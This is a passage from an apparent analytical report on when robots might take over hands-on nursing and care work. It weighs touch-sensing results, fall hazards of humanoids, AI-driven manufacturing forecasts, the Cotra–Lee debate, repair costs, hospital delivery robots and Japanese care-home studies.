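A test of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra weakens Brooks's argument about the form of the data. Some touch sensors contain a tiny camera that films a soft pad from behind as objects dent it. Their output is an ordinary image, so an AI model can use methods developed for vision. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, gave Astra such images with one to three demonstrations per task. In one set of simulated tasks, its success rate rose from 76% without touch to 94% with it. In another, it rose only from 81% to 82%. Astra still could not sort objects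 reliably by weight, and simulated touch data is cleaner than data from real sensors.

All these experiments involved objects rather than people. Xiang and colleagues left out soft materials, and the softest item in the Toyota tests was a sponge. Unlike a patient, a marker pen doesn't bruise, tense up or pull away, and the robot succeeded if it got the pen out of the bag, however hard it squeezed. A better test for care would be whether touch helps a robot tell a caught sleeve from a tightened muscle without hurting anyone. The 2026 results are good evidence that touch helps with hidden contact, but until somebody runs such a test, they are weak evidence that robots can handle a frail person safely.

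### What happens when a humanoid falls

Brooks's second argument applies even to a humanoid with perfect hands. People walk efficiently because their bodies are springy. The Achilles tendon stores energy at each step and returns it at the next, and mechanical walkers can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Most humanoids are stiff. When sensors in their feet detect that they are starting to tip, powerful motors swing a leg into place or push against the floor within a fraction of a second. If this fails, the fast-moving legs can hit anyone nearby.

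A humanoid also falls when it loses power. An ordinary robot arm is usually safe once somebody presses the emergency stop, because its brakes lock it in place. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a humanoid can topple even with every joint locked. They put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and say a collapsing robot could trap an elderly person underneath.

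The energy released in a fall is

E = m × g × h

where m is the robot's mass, g is the strength of gravity (9.8 newtons per kilogram) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the average humanoid releases

66 × 9.8 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules

That is the energy of a 20-kilogram sack after a 2.7-metre fall. If the robot tips over like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour.

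Suppose the same robot is half as tall. Its length, width and depth all halve, so its mass falls to an eighth, about 8 kilograms. Its centre of mass also drops half as far, so the fall releases about 33 joules, one-sixteenth as much. Making a robot s times larger in every direction multiplies the energy of a fall by s⁴. Brooks calculates that keeping a robot balanced takes eight times as much energy when its size doubles, but he counts only the extra mass. The greater height doubles the energy of a fall again. A small humanoid that seems harmless in a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to the danger of a full-sized one. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking, which would prevent it from helping a patient to the toilet.

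The calculation gives the total energy, and a person nearby would absorb only part of it. A robot leaning over a bed would also fall a shorter distance, but onto someone who may be unable to move. Ordinary speed limits would not help. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains how engineers calculate a safe speed for a robot from the force at which contact starts to hurt. Software can slow an arm to that speed, but not a robot that has lost power and is falling.

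Engineers have started to make falls less damaging, mainly for the robot. In *SafeFall* (2025), a robot learned to turn and put out an arm as it fell, which cut the peak contact force by 68% in simulation. The arm protects the robot's head and hands, but it could strike a patient. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes padding that kept a real humanoid undamaged through slips, trips and power cuts. Padding would also soften the impact on a person, but the robot's full weight would still land on them.

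A simpler solution is to replace the legs with wheels. Holson favours what he calls centaur robots, with a head and arms on a wheeled base, because they are much easier to make safe. Brooks expects most "humanoids" to have wheels within 15 years. Hospitals and care homes have level floors and lifts because beds and wheelchairs need them, so legs would add little there.

Wheels don't remove every risk of tipping. Suppose a robot holds a 70-kilogram patient 40 centimetres in front of its front wheels, and its own centre of mass is 30 centimetres behind them. To avoid tipping forward, it must weigh at least

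70 × 40 ÷ 30 ≈ 93 kilograms

That is about 40% more than the average humanoid, without allowing for a patient who struggles. Patient hoists solve the problem with long legs that slide under the bed, and a robot could use the same design. The difficulty of balancing is therefore a good reason to doubt that two-legged humanoids will soon lift patients, but it does little to show that all care robots will take decades. Balance matters most in private homes with stairs, where a wheeled robot might have to stay on one floor.

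## The case that general AI and mass production will shorten the wait

Brooks expects slow progress because he has watched human engineers struggle with robot hands for decades. Some forecasters think AI will soon do most of those engineers' work: designing better hands, writing better control software and planning robot factories. If they are right, past progress in robotics is a poor guide to when a capable care robot will arrive, because that depends mostly on when general AI arrives.

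The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, is one of the best-known groups to argue this. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the expected order of events on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. AI companies would first automate their own research, and the faster research would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. At that point, most people outside the companies would still be working much as they do now. Robots would then improve quickly, because perhaps a million copies of a superintelligent AI would be working on them.

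Robots currently need far more practice than a new care assistant does, and training data is scarce. Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence would still learn to operate them very quickly, since by definition it learns from as little data as a person. But the definition doesn't show that anyone can build such an AI, or that it would learn to handle a frightened patient as easily as it learns to write code. Kokotajlo expects manufacturing enough robots to be a bigger bottleneck than controlling them.

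### From AI researchers to millions of robots

In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments waive regulations in special economic zones, factories switch to making robots, and AI directs human builders through their phones and smart glasses. Other forecasts focus on how fast industry could expand. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), presented as a rough research note, estimates how fast robots could build more robots. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) does the same for a whole economy. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* considers how fast car factories could switch to making robots, and Kokotajlo gave a faster estimate in its online comments in January 2025.

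| Source | Starting point | Robots | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers (August 2027) | A million a month, of all kinds | About 16 months |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence (December 2027) | A million a month, of all kinds | About a year |
| Kokotajlo's comment | Superintelligence | A billion humanoids a year | About a year |
| Binder | AI that can do people's cognitive work | Tens of millions | A few years |
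| Forethought | Perfected humanoid robots | Millions | Years |
| Todd | Robots that can do many physical jobs | A billion a year | Perhaps under five years |

Forethought and Todd start from robots that already work, so their figures leave out development time. Kokotajlo's two estimates are both for roughly a year after superintelligence, but one is a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is about 80 times fewer than the billion in the other.

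The scenario's pace is based on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft. Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster than people did then. He argued that Elon Musk builds up factories perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, which suggests that human managers are far from the limit, and that superintelligence should therefore be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is reasonable evidence that factories could be converted faster, but weak evidence for any particular speed.

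Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many humanoids factories could make under ordinary human managers if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027. They thought output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The AI 2027 scenario has more robots than this two years sooner, though not all of them are humanoids.

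Forethought estimated the doubling time in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of factories and equipment they owned. At that rate, the equipment would take about two years to reproduce itself, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate assumes a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in about five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly would lengthen that to between one and two years. Overall, Forethought concluded more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years each, rather than months or decades.

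Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Assuming no new inventions, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Binder also argued that hardware is not the bottleneck. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch.

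However, Binder's economy consists mainly of mines, machinery and factories, and Binder points out that it would grow just as fast whether or not AI could replace doctors or babysitters. A billion robots could build other robots without any of them being able to wash a patient. They would make care robots cheaper and give AI plenty of experience of physical work, but somebody would still have to develop the skills robots need for touching people.

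Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how AI would develop those skills. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for detailed engineering studies of what large numbers of capable AIs could build, and names only one public example, Binder's work on energy. A similar study of a robot hand would have to specify the hand's sensors and motors, how long they last, and how many rounds of testing the hand needs. Without such a study, the claim that AI will solve dexterity quickly rests on a general expectation about intelligence.

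### The Cotra–Lee debate

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated these questions in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI can do. Lee is the journalist who compared Google's robot model RT-2 to GPT-3.

They debated when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died. The systems would have to maintain power stations, repair robots, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. This is far harder than building a care robot, which people can manufacture, repair and charge. AI that could run mines and chip factories and learn new physical jobs could probably also learn to wash people, even though self-sufficiency would not require it.

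Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots' software or hardware is further behind. Cotra leans towards software. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once, because companies already make thousands of humanoids a year. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. He points to the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements, and to the difficulty of picking something up without crushing it.

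Teleoperation offers a partial test of Cotra's view, because a person does the robot's thinking. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* described a student-built robot that can empty a dishwasher, fold laundry and make a bed under remote control. Its parts cost about $30,000. This supports Cotra on housework, but it is weaker evidence about care, because the operator would need to feel a patient's arm tighten.

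Lee's bigger worry is durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot may need repairs after a few days because an elbow motor has worn out. He is cautious partly because he has been wrong before. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company, Starship, has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, since the hardware already worked, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance labour and thin profits.

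Brooks makes a similar point about driverless taxis: making a technology work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels, if production were doubling every year and everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said repairability is much harder to forecast. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the characteristics of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

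Annual production would have to double 12.6 times to go from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 100 million a year. If that took 10 to 20 years, each doubling would take about 10 to 19 months, which is close to Binder's pace. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when this growth starts. Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already be part of the trend, while Lee thinks it will start only with a much better machine.

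They also discussed an easier milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work that robots can't. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough, but Lee thought it would probably take tens of millions. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there for the remaining 1%.

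The same would be true of care. A Japanese carer helps someone move or use the toilet 30 to 40 times a day. A robot that could manage 99% of these tasks would need help about once every three days. In a care home, a member of staff could come from the next room, but an old person living alone might have to wait for hours.

Lee also doubted that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on such knowledge wherever it is profitable, and that more intelligent AI will be able to read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

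Nursing also depends on unwritten knowledge. The worst student in the Norwegian study of cannula insertion knew the rule about angles but still failed every attempt. Cotra's first answer could work for nursing if enough carers recorded what they do and feel. Her second answer is less convincing, because a robot can't keep practising on the same frail person's veins.

Cotra also thought superintelligence might skip conventional robots and design tiny machines based on biology. Lee accepted that sufficiently intelligent AI could probably match the human body, but thought doing so might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He said aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers still can't build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

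Both said what would change their minds. Cotra would look for improvement in robot hands and general-purpose robotics, and would expect a longer wait if progress stopped. Lee would expect an earlier date if humanoids became cheap, numerous and easy to repair, even with poor hands, because people could fit machines with bigger knobs. Lee's test is sensible for factories but poor for nursing, because nobody can make a patient's buttons, veins and stiff joints easier to handle.

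### How many doublings care would need

The United States had about 1.44 million nursing assistants in 2024, so one robot for every ten would mean 144,000 robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The number of doublings needed for a single year's output to reach 144,000 is

log₂(144,000 ÷ 16,000) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2

That assumes every humanoid in the world goes to American care. If 5% did, factories would have to make 2.88 million a year, which would take 7.5 doublings. The table shows the first year in which output would be high enough.

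| Share of humanoids going to US care | World output needed per year | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 144,000 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 5% | 2.88 million | 2033 | 2040 |

Counting robots from earlier years as well would bring the dates forward by one year at the faster pace and three at the slower, if the old robots still worked. One robot for every ten workers is also more help than it sounds, because a robot that could work 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would put in as many hours as three or four full-time carers. However, much of the demand comes at mealtimes and in the morning.

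Recent growth has been faster than either pace. Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, and Bank of America expected shipments of 90,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which they consider a better guide, doubled every ten months. Output of factory arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

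Parts could also limit production. Each main joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If no other industry used any, existing factories would make enough precision reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think normal expansion could raise this to between 1.5 and 3 million by 2030. Their figures are for robots with simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised parts in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

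Production alone is therefore unlikely to delay care robots for decades. The main weakness of the calculation is that the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 could not do the work. The table shows how soon factories could supply enough robots if a suitable design existed, but not when someone will develop one. If that takes until 2035, companies may already be making millions of less capable humanoids and could switch some of their factories to the new model.

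### What repairs would cost

Todd estimates that mass production could reduce the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000, assuming that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they have for solar power. Ten doublings would then cut the price to about a tenth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Todd also assumes that a robot works day and night for three years and that annual maintenance costs a third of its price.

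A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* thought this far too low. A car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American driver. If a robot wears out in a similar way, its yearly maintenance might cost 220% of its price. Spreading the price and maintenance over every hour of the year gives

cost per hour = price × (1/3 + yearly maintenance as a share of price) ÷ 8,760

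| Price of robot | Maintenance at 33% a year | Maintenance at 220% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.76 an hour | $2.89 an hour |
| $100,000 | $7.61 an hour | $28.92 an hour |

Binder uses $30 an hour as an example of what a human worker costs. Even at the commenter's high figure, a $10,000 robot would therefore be much cheaper than a person, but a $100,000 robot would save almost nothing. Electricity would add about three cents an hour. The cost of running the AI is harder to predict, though Todd expects it to fall quickly.

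The cost of replacing hands could make these figures wrong. Replacing a pair of Wuji Hands after every 300,000 grasps would cost about $75,000 a year, or about $26 an hour, for a robot working one shift a day, not counting the rest of the robot. If AI designed a hand that cost the same but lasted ten times as long, this would fall to $2.60 an hour. Lee is therefore right to treat durability as a central question, though for nursing the durability of the fingers matters more than that of the elbow.

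AI could speed up the development of better robot hands, but testing their durability would still take time. A hand that makes 1,920 grasps a day would make about 2.1 million in three years. A test rig making one grasp every two seconds could reproduce that wear in seven weeks. AI could test hundreds of designs side by side and drop the weak ones early. Even if each new design had to wait for the previous test to finish, ten rounds would take about 16 months, much less than the decades that Brooks's argument suggests.

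### What progress in mathematics and coding shows about robots

AI's progress in 2026 supports the claim that it will soon do much of the research. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update. If superintelligence followed a year or two after automated coding, and robots a few years after that, large numbers of capable robots could arrive in the first half of the 2030s. Trials with frail patients and official approval would take more time.

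The same progress is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could improve robots. Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling every four months. By July 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. But companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill, and both coding and mathematics benefit from fast, automatic feedback that robots lack.

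METR also counts a task length as within AI's reach when AI succeeds at half the tasks of that length. By METR's rule of thumb, AI always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A care home could not replace its staff with robots that had a similar record, because they would never complete about a third of their tasks, however often they tried.

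The advances still matter for robots in two ways. First, AI that writes good code can write the simulators, control software and training programs that roboticists now spend much of their time on. Second, AI researchers had expected AI to take until about 2050 to produce publishable mathematics, but less than three years later an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which Wiblin counts among the year's main evidence. Their mistake is a reason to give less weight to confident forecasts that dexterity will take decades, but it isn't a basis for predicting a particular earlier date.

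Tests of general-purpose models controlling robots are more direct evidence. The ordinary image-and-text model that Physical Intelligence tried in 2025 failed at every household task, while GPT-6 Astra did well in simulation a year later. The tasks were different, so the two results don't show a trend, but they fit Cotra's view that better general AI can make existing robot bodies more useful. But Astra's trouble with judging weight would matter in care, because a carer has to judge from the first moment of a lift how much of their own weight the patient is supporting.

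## The case that robots will take over parts of nursing and people will keep the job

Many labour forecasters, nursing organisations and researchers who study care work expect machines to take over some of a nurse's tasks but not the job. They argue that ageing populations will add more care work than machines can save, and that patients will still want a person to do much of it. This forecast is about whether employers will replace workers, so it could be right even if robots able to do the physical work arrive in the 2030s.

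### Employment forecasts for 2035

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions of how AI will change the American job market. The table shows how much forecasters expected employment to change between 2025 and 2035, as of 5 December 2026.

| Occupation | Median change | Middle range (25% to 75%) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 |
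| Physicians | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% | 50 |
| Janitors and cleaners | −2.8% | −16.8% to +6.8% | 52 |
| Labourers and movers | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% | 49 |
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 |
| All US employment | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 61 |

Of the 15 occupations on the Hub, nurses have the highest median forecast and software developers the lowest. Forecasters give just under a 25% chance that the country will have fewer nurses in 2035 than in 2025. They also expect nurses' hourly pay to rise by 10.8%, compared with 3% for employees in general, which suggests they don't expect robots to compete for the work soon.

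Some of them explain their reasoning on Metaculus' *Registered Nurses* page. Zaldath expects AI to handle some routine administration but thinks the ageing population will affect demand far more. Yann Riviere expects each nurse to get much more done by 2035 but still thinks that ageing and "the hands-on nature of care" will protect the occupation. In a post announcing the Hub, Metaculus says that forecasters also consider how quickly robots will spread and which jobs the public will fight to keep human.

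This reasoning partly assumes its conclusion. Anyone who thinks nurses' jobs are safe because care is hands-on is already assuming that robots won't do much hands-on care by 2035, so the employment forecast isn't separate evidence that they won't.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth, with 5.6% more registered nurses in 2035 than in 2025, or about 194,700 more jobs, according to WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures. Metaculus's median would mean roughly 409,000 more jobs on the same base. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau also projects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides. That equals about one in seven of all the jobs the Bureau expects the economy to add.

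The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the growth in healthcare to ageing and chronic disease. But according to the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the method assumes technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and is "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. The projection therefore describes the job market if robots change little, and isn't evidence about whether they will.

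### Why employment reveals little about capability

The number of nurses depends on how much nursing patients need and how much of it machines save:

employment in 2035 ÷ employment in 2025 = (1 + g) × (1 − s)

Here g is the growth in the amount of nursing work, and s is the share of that work that machines save. Metaculus's median of +11.8% fits many combinations. Machines might save nothing while the work grows by 11.8%. Or the work might grow by 30% while machines save 14% of it:

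1.30 × 0.86 ≈ 1.118

Somebody who knows only the number of nurses can't tell these two futures apart.

Registered nurses are also a poor group for measuring the effects of care robots. On the Singapore wards that Sumner and colleagues studied, registered nurses spent only about 5% of their day on washing, feeding and similar care. If American nurses divide their time similarly, a robot that did all of this work perfectly in every hospital would offset less than half of the growth that Metaculus forecasters expect. The Hub has no forecast for nursing assistants, who do far more of this work.

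Employment would also respond late. Patrick Molgaard, another Metaculus forecaster, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their work was already effectively obsolete. A decline in nursing jobs might also involve few dismissals. The Bureau expects about 180,800 openings for registered nurses a year, 89% of which replace people who change occupation or stop working. Those replacements equal about 4.7% of the workforce each year, so a hospital could shrink its nursing staff fairly quickly just by hiring less.

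In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne addressed capability more directly, estimating how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They put registered nurses at 0.9%, among the safest, and estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk. They and a group of machine-learning researchers had judged 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended those judgements to the rest. Nothing since has contradicted the figure for nurses. But machine-learning researchers also expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022, so their 2013 judgements of physical work deserve little weight today.

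### What delivery robots save, and for whom

The best American example of partial automation is Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm and locking drawers that carries things around hospitals but doesn't treat or handle patients. The American Nurses Association worked with its maker, Diligent Robotics, on a study of three Texas hospitals that tried it. Tietze and McBride (2020), in *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, concluded that such robots suit repetitive, low-risk tasks and are neither able nor intended to replace nurses. Most nurses said that Moxi gave them more time to talk with patients who were going home, according to *Illinois health system rolls out robotic nursing assistant* in Becker's Hospital Review. This claim rests on the nurses' impressions rather than measured time, and the maker had an interest in the result.

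Marshall (2022), the chief nurse at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, describes a trial there in which two Moxis began work on four wards in September 2021. The robots took 25 minutes on average from request to delivery, which staff thought was about four times faster than before.

Much of the time Moxi saved went to staff other than nurses. When Moxi delivered supplies, it relieved the central supply staff. When it carried laboratory samples that didn't fit the hospital's pneumatic tubes, it relieved the porters, who could spend more time moving patients. Fetching patients' belongings from the security office did save nurses a trip. Bringing medicines from a distant pharmacy was mainly meant to get patients home sooner.

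Hospitals' impressive published totals for the time and effort robots save need to be read with care. Scottsdale Institute's *NorthShore Edward-Elmhurst Health's Moxi Robot* reports that in six months, robots at one Illinois hospital group made 9,299 deliveries, travelled 1,583 miles, and saved staff about 3.6 million steps and 5,184 hours. That is 2,272 steps for each mile the robots travelled, the same ratio as in Marshall's figures for Los Angeles, so somebody apparently calculated the steps from the robots' mileage instead of measuring how much less the staff walked.

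The hours look too generous as well:

5,184 × 60 ÷ 9,299 ≈ 33 minutes saved per delivery

1,583 ÷ 9,299 ≈ 0.17 miles travelled per delivery

A person walks 0.17 miles in about three and a half minutes. Waiting for lifts and looking for equipment would add to that, but probably not half an hour each time. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, cites an estimate that Moxi will save nurses up to 30% of their shift. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* estimates that transport of every kind takes only 10.5% of nursing time. If that is right, no delivery robot could save 30%. Researchers would have to time nurses before and after the robots arrive to find the real saving.

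Some hospitals have decided that the saving isn't worth the price. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state, introduced 14 Moxis in 2023 and had dropped them by early 2025, according to Nurse.org's *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Nurses said the robots got in the way and needed people's help to change floors, and MultiCare said staff didn't use them enough to justify the cost. Others still use the robots, with nearly 100 Moxis now working in more than 25 hospitals. They have completed over 1.25 million tasks.

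That is only about four robots per hospital, for work that involves no contact with a patient's body. Cedars-Sinai, with 900 beds, had three in early 2026, one more than in its trial. Marshall doesn't expect robots to move on to handling patients. "Robots touch things and people touch people," he told CBS News in *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*, adding that a robot could never help someone brush their teeth. The quote describes Moxi accurately, but the claim about brushing teeth is a prediction, and Moxi's record is no evidence for it because Moxi wasn't designed for such tasks. An executive at a hospital in Rochester, New York, which has eight of the robots, told CBS News that they need no overtime pay and take no sick days. Managers who value that in a delivery robot would presumably value it in one that could wash people.

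### Robots that added work

Care homes in Japan have tried robots that work directly with residents. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in one home as it introduced three of them: Hug, which helps staff lift residents; Paro, a robotic seal meant to comfort them; and Pepper, a small humanoid that entertained them. In *Robots vs migrants?* (2019), Wright found that the robots gave carers more tasks, made some of their work less skilled and raised the home's costs. The home eventually returned the robots, according to *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's later book.

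Wright explains why in *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing. Staff had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which took time away from talking with residents, the part of the job they regarded as skilled. Although more than 80% of the carers reported back pain, they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other robots, partly because they felt it moved people "like a piece of luggage". They weren't hostile to technology in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners.

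A lifting robot may also fail because it takes too long to set up, even if it lifts well. The carers in Kato and colleagues' study moved residents or took them to the toilet 30 to 40 times a day, which took up about 15% of their day. In an eight-hour shift, that is only about two minutes each time. A robot that takes two minutes to fetch and position would save no time, though it may still spare the carer's back.

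Wright studied a single home, and its robots were far less capable than today's; none could do a carer's job without a carer present. The fieldwork is good evidence that a robot with a narrow skill can create work for the people around it, but much weaker evidence about a robot that could walk into a room, wash someone and put itself away.

### Robots and staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Larger studies have since found that homes with robots employ more people. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. The homes with robots had about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses than those without, after allowing for size, residents' needs and other differences.

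This doesn't show that robots caused the difference, because a home may buy robots when it can't find staff. The researchers therefore used large differences in how many robots Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise, which seemed unrelated to local staffing. Homes in the more generous prefectures were more likely to buy robots, so if they also employed more people, the robots were a plausible cause. The researchers estimated that having robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, and made homes less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

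All of the increase was among workers on flexible, often part-time contracts. The survey didn't record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time ones would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of work done by people may not have changed.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The subsidies usually paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, and the most common robots were monitoring devices that alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed. Only 8% of homes had robots for moving people, and 3% had robots for bathing. A bedside alarm seems unlikely to lead a home to take on a quarter more staff. The smaller differences in the simple comparison seem more realistic, though they don't show that robots caused them.

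Three of the same researchers surveyed nursing homes again in 2020 and 2022. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people per home. Homes with more robots also lost fewer workers, restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bedsores. But robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024) that as robots did a larger share of some tasks, carers put more of their effort into "human touch" work.

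These results fit with Wright's better than they first appear to. A monitoring device saves staff from walking to a room to check on somebody and needs little attention, while Hug, Paro and Pepper needed a person beside them. The evidence also comes from different people. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, and over 85% agreed that robots reduced the physical burden of moving residents, whereas Wright observed the people who would have had to use the robots.

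### Whether people want a person

If patients insist on being cared for by people, nursing could remain a human occupation even if robots could do the work perfectly. Some evidence points that way. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about leaving bathing, feeding and companionship to them. They also cite a survey in Hungary in which people caring for relatives were keen on robots that assist with movement or call for help, but more hesitant about using them for feeding and personal care. Jason Danely, an anthropologist who interviewed family carers in Japan, told Wright that they talked constantly about touch and physical closeness.

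These are all carers' views, and patients may see things differently. A carer who finds meaning in washing someone has a reason to keep doing it. The person being washed may value the company, or may be embarrassed to have a stranger clean them and prefer a machine. People also answer such questions by imagining the robots they have seen, which are mostly clumsy.

A preference for human carers protects jobs only if somebody pays for it. By the earlier estimate, a $10,000 robot would cost less than $3 an hour, against about $30 for a person. Families who would choose a human carer at equal prices might choose a robot if the human cost ten times as much, and so might the governments and insurers that pay for much of the care. Some would probably buy a mixture, with a robot for night-time toilet visits and a person for an hour's conversation, which would preserve human contact but need far fewer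 paid hours of human work.

### If robots don't stay limited

People who expect general-purpose care robots reply that most of this evidence comes from machines that can't do the job. Moxi carries boxes, and the Japanese robots mostly monitored beds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes ordinary technical progress. An ageing population needs more care, but it needs more human carers only while machines can't provide that care.

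The employment formula shows how much depends on this assumption. If the amount of care work grows by 30%, employment rises as long as machines save less than 23% of the work, and falls once they save more. Registered nurses spend so little time on washing and lifting that care robots alone would be unlikely to push them past that point, although AI that wrote their records might. Carers in nursing homes are more exposed. The four kinds of direct care that Kato and colleagues timed took up about half of the working day, so robots that did half of that care would save 25% of the work:

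1.30 × 0.75 = 0.975

Employment would fall slightly despite the growing need. If robots did all four kinds of care, it would fall by 35%.

Staff shortages would delay job losses. The Japanese government expects the country to be 570,000 care workers short by 2040, and a home with empty posts would probably use robots to fill them before cutting anyone's job. Staffing rules might protect jobs less than they seem to. Japan requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, but its long-stay homes have one for every 1.2. By headcount, they could lose more than half of these staff before breaking the rule, although many work part-time, so the real margin is smaller.

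The argument for partial automation is therefore fairly strong for registered nurses up to 2035, since Metaculus forecasters don't expect even a nappy-changing robot to be on sale until about 2041. It is weaker for care assistants, and weaker still for the 2040s. Employment numbers would be a slow and ambiguous sign of change in either job. Change would show up much sooner in the hours of human care per resident in homes that had bought robots able to wash or lift people.

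## Whether robot skills carry over to new objects and places

A robot that has folded thousands of towels in one laundry may fail in another. Roboticists use "transfer" to mean success with objects, places or tasks that were not in a robot's training. People who expect capable care robots by the mid-2030s are counting on transfer, because nobody could train a robot separately for every ward, nightdress and patient. Those who expect robots to take over only parts of nursing mostly assume that transfer will stay weak.

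### Fourteen tasks in early 2026

In early 2026 Epoch AI rated how far robots had got with 14 tasks, none of which was hands-on care.

| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
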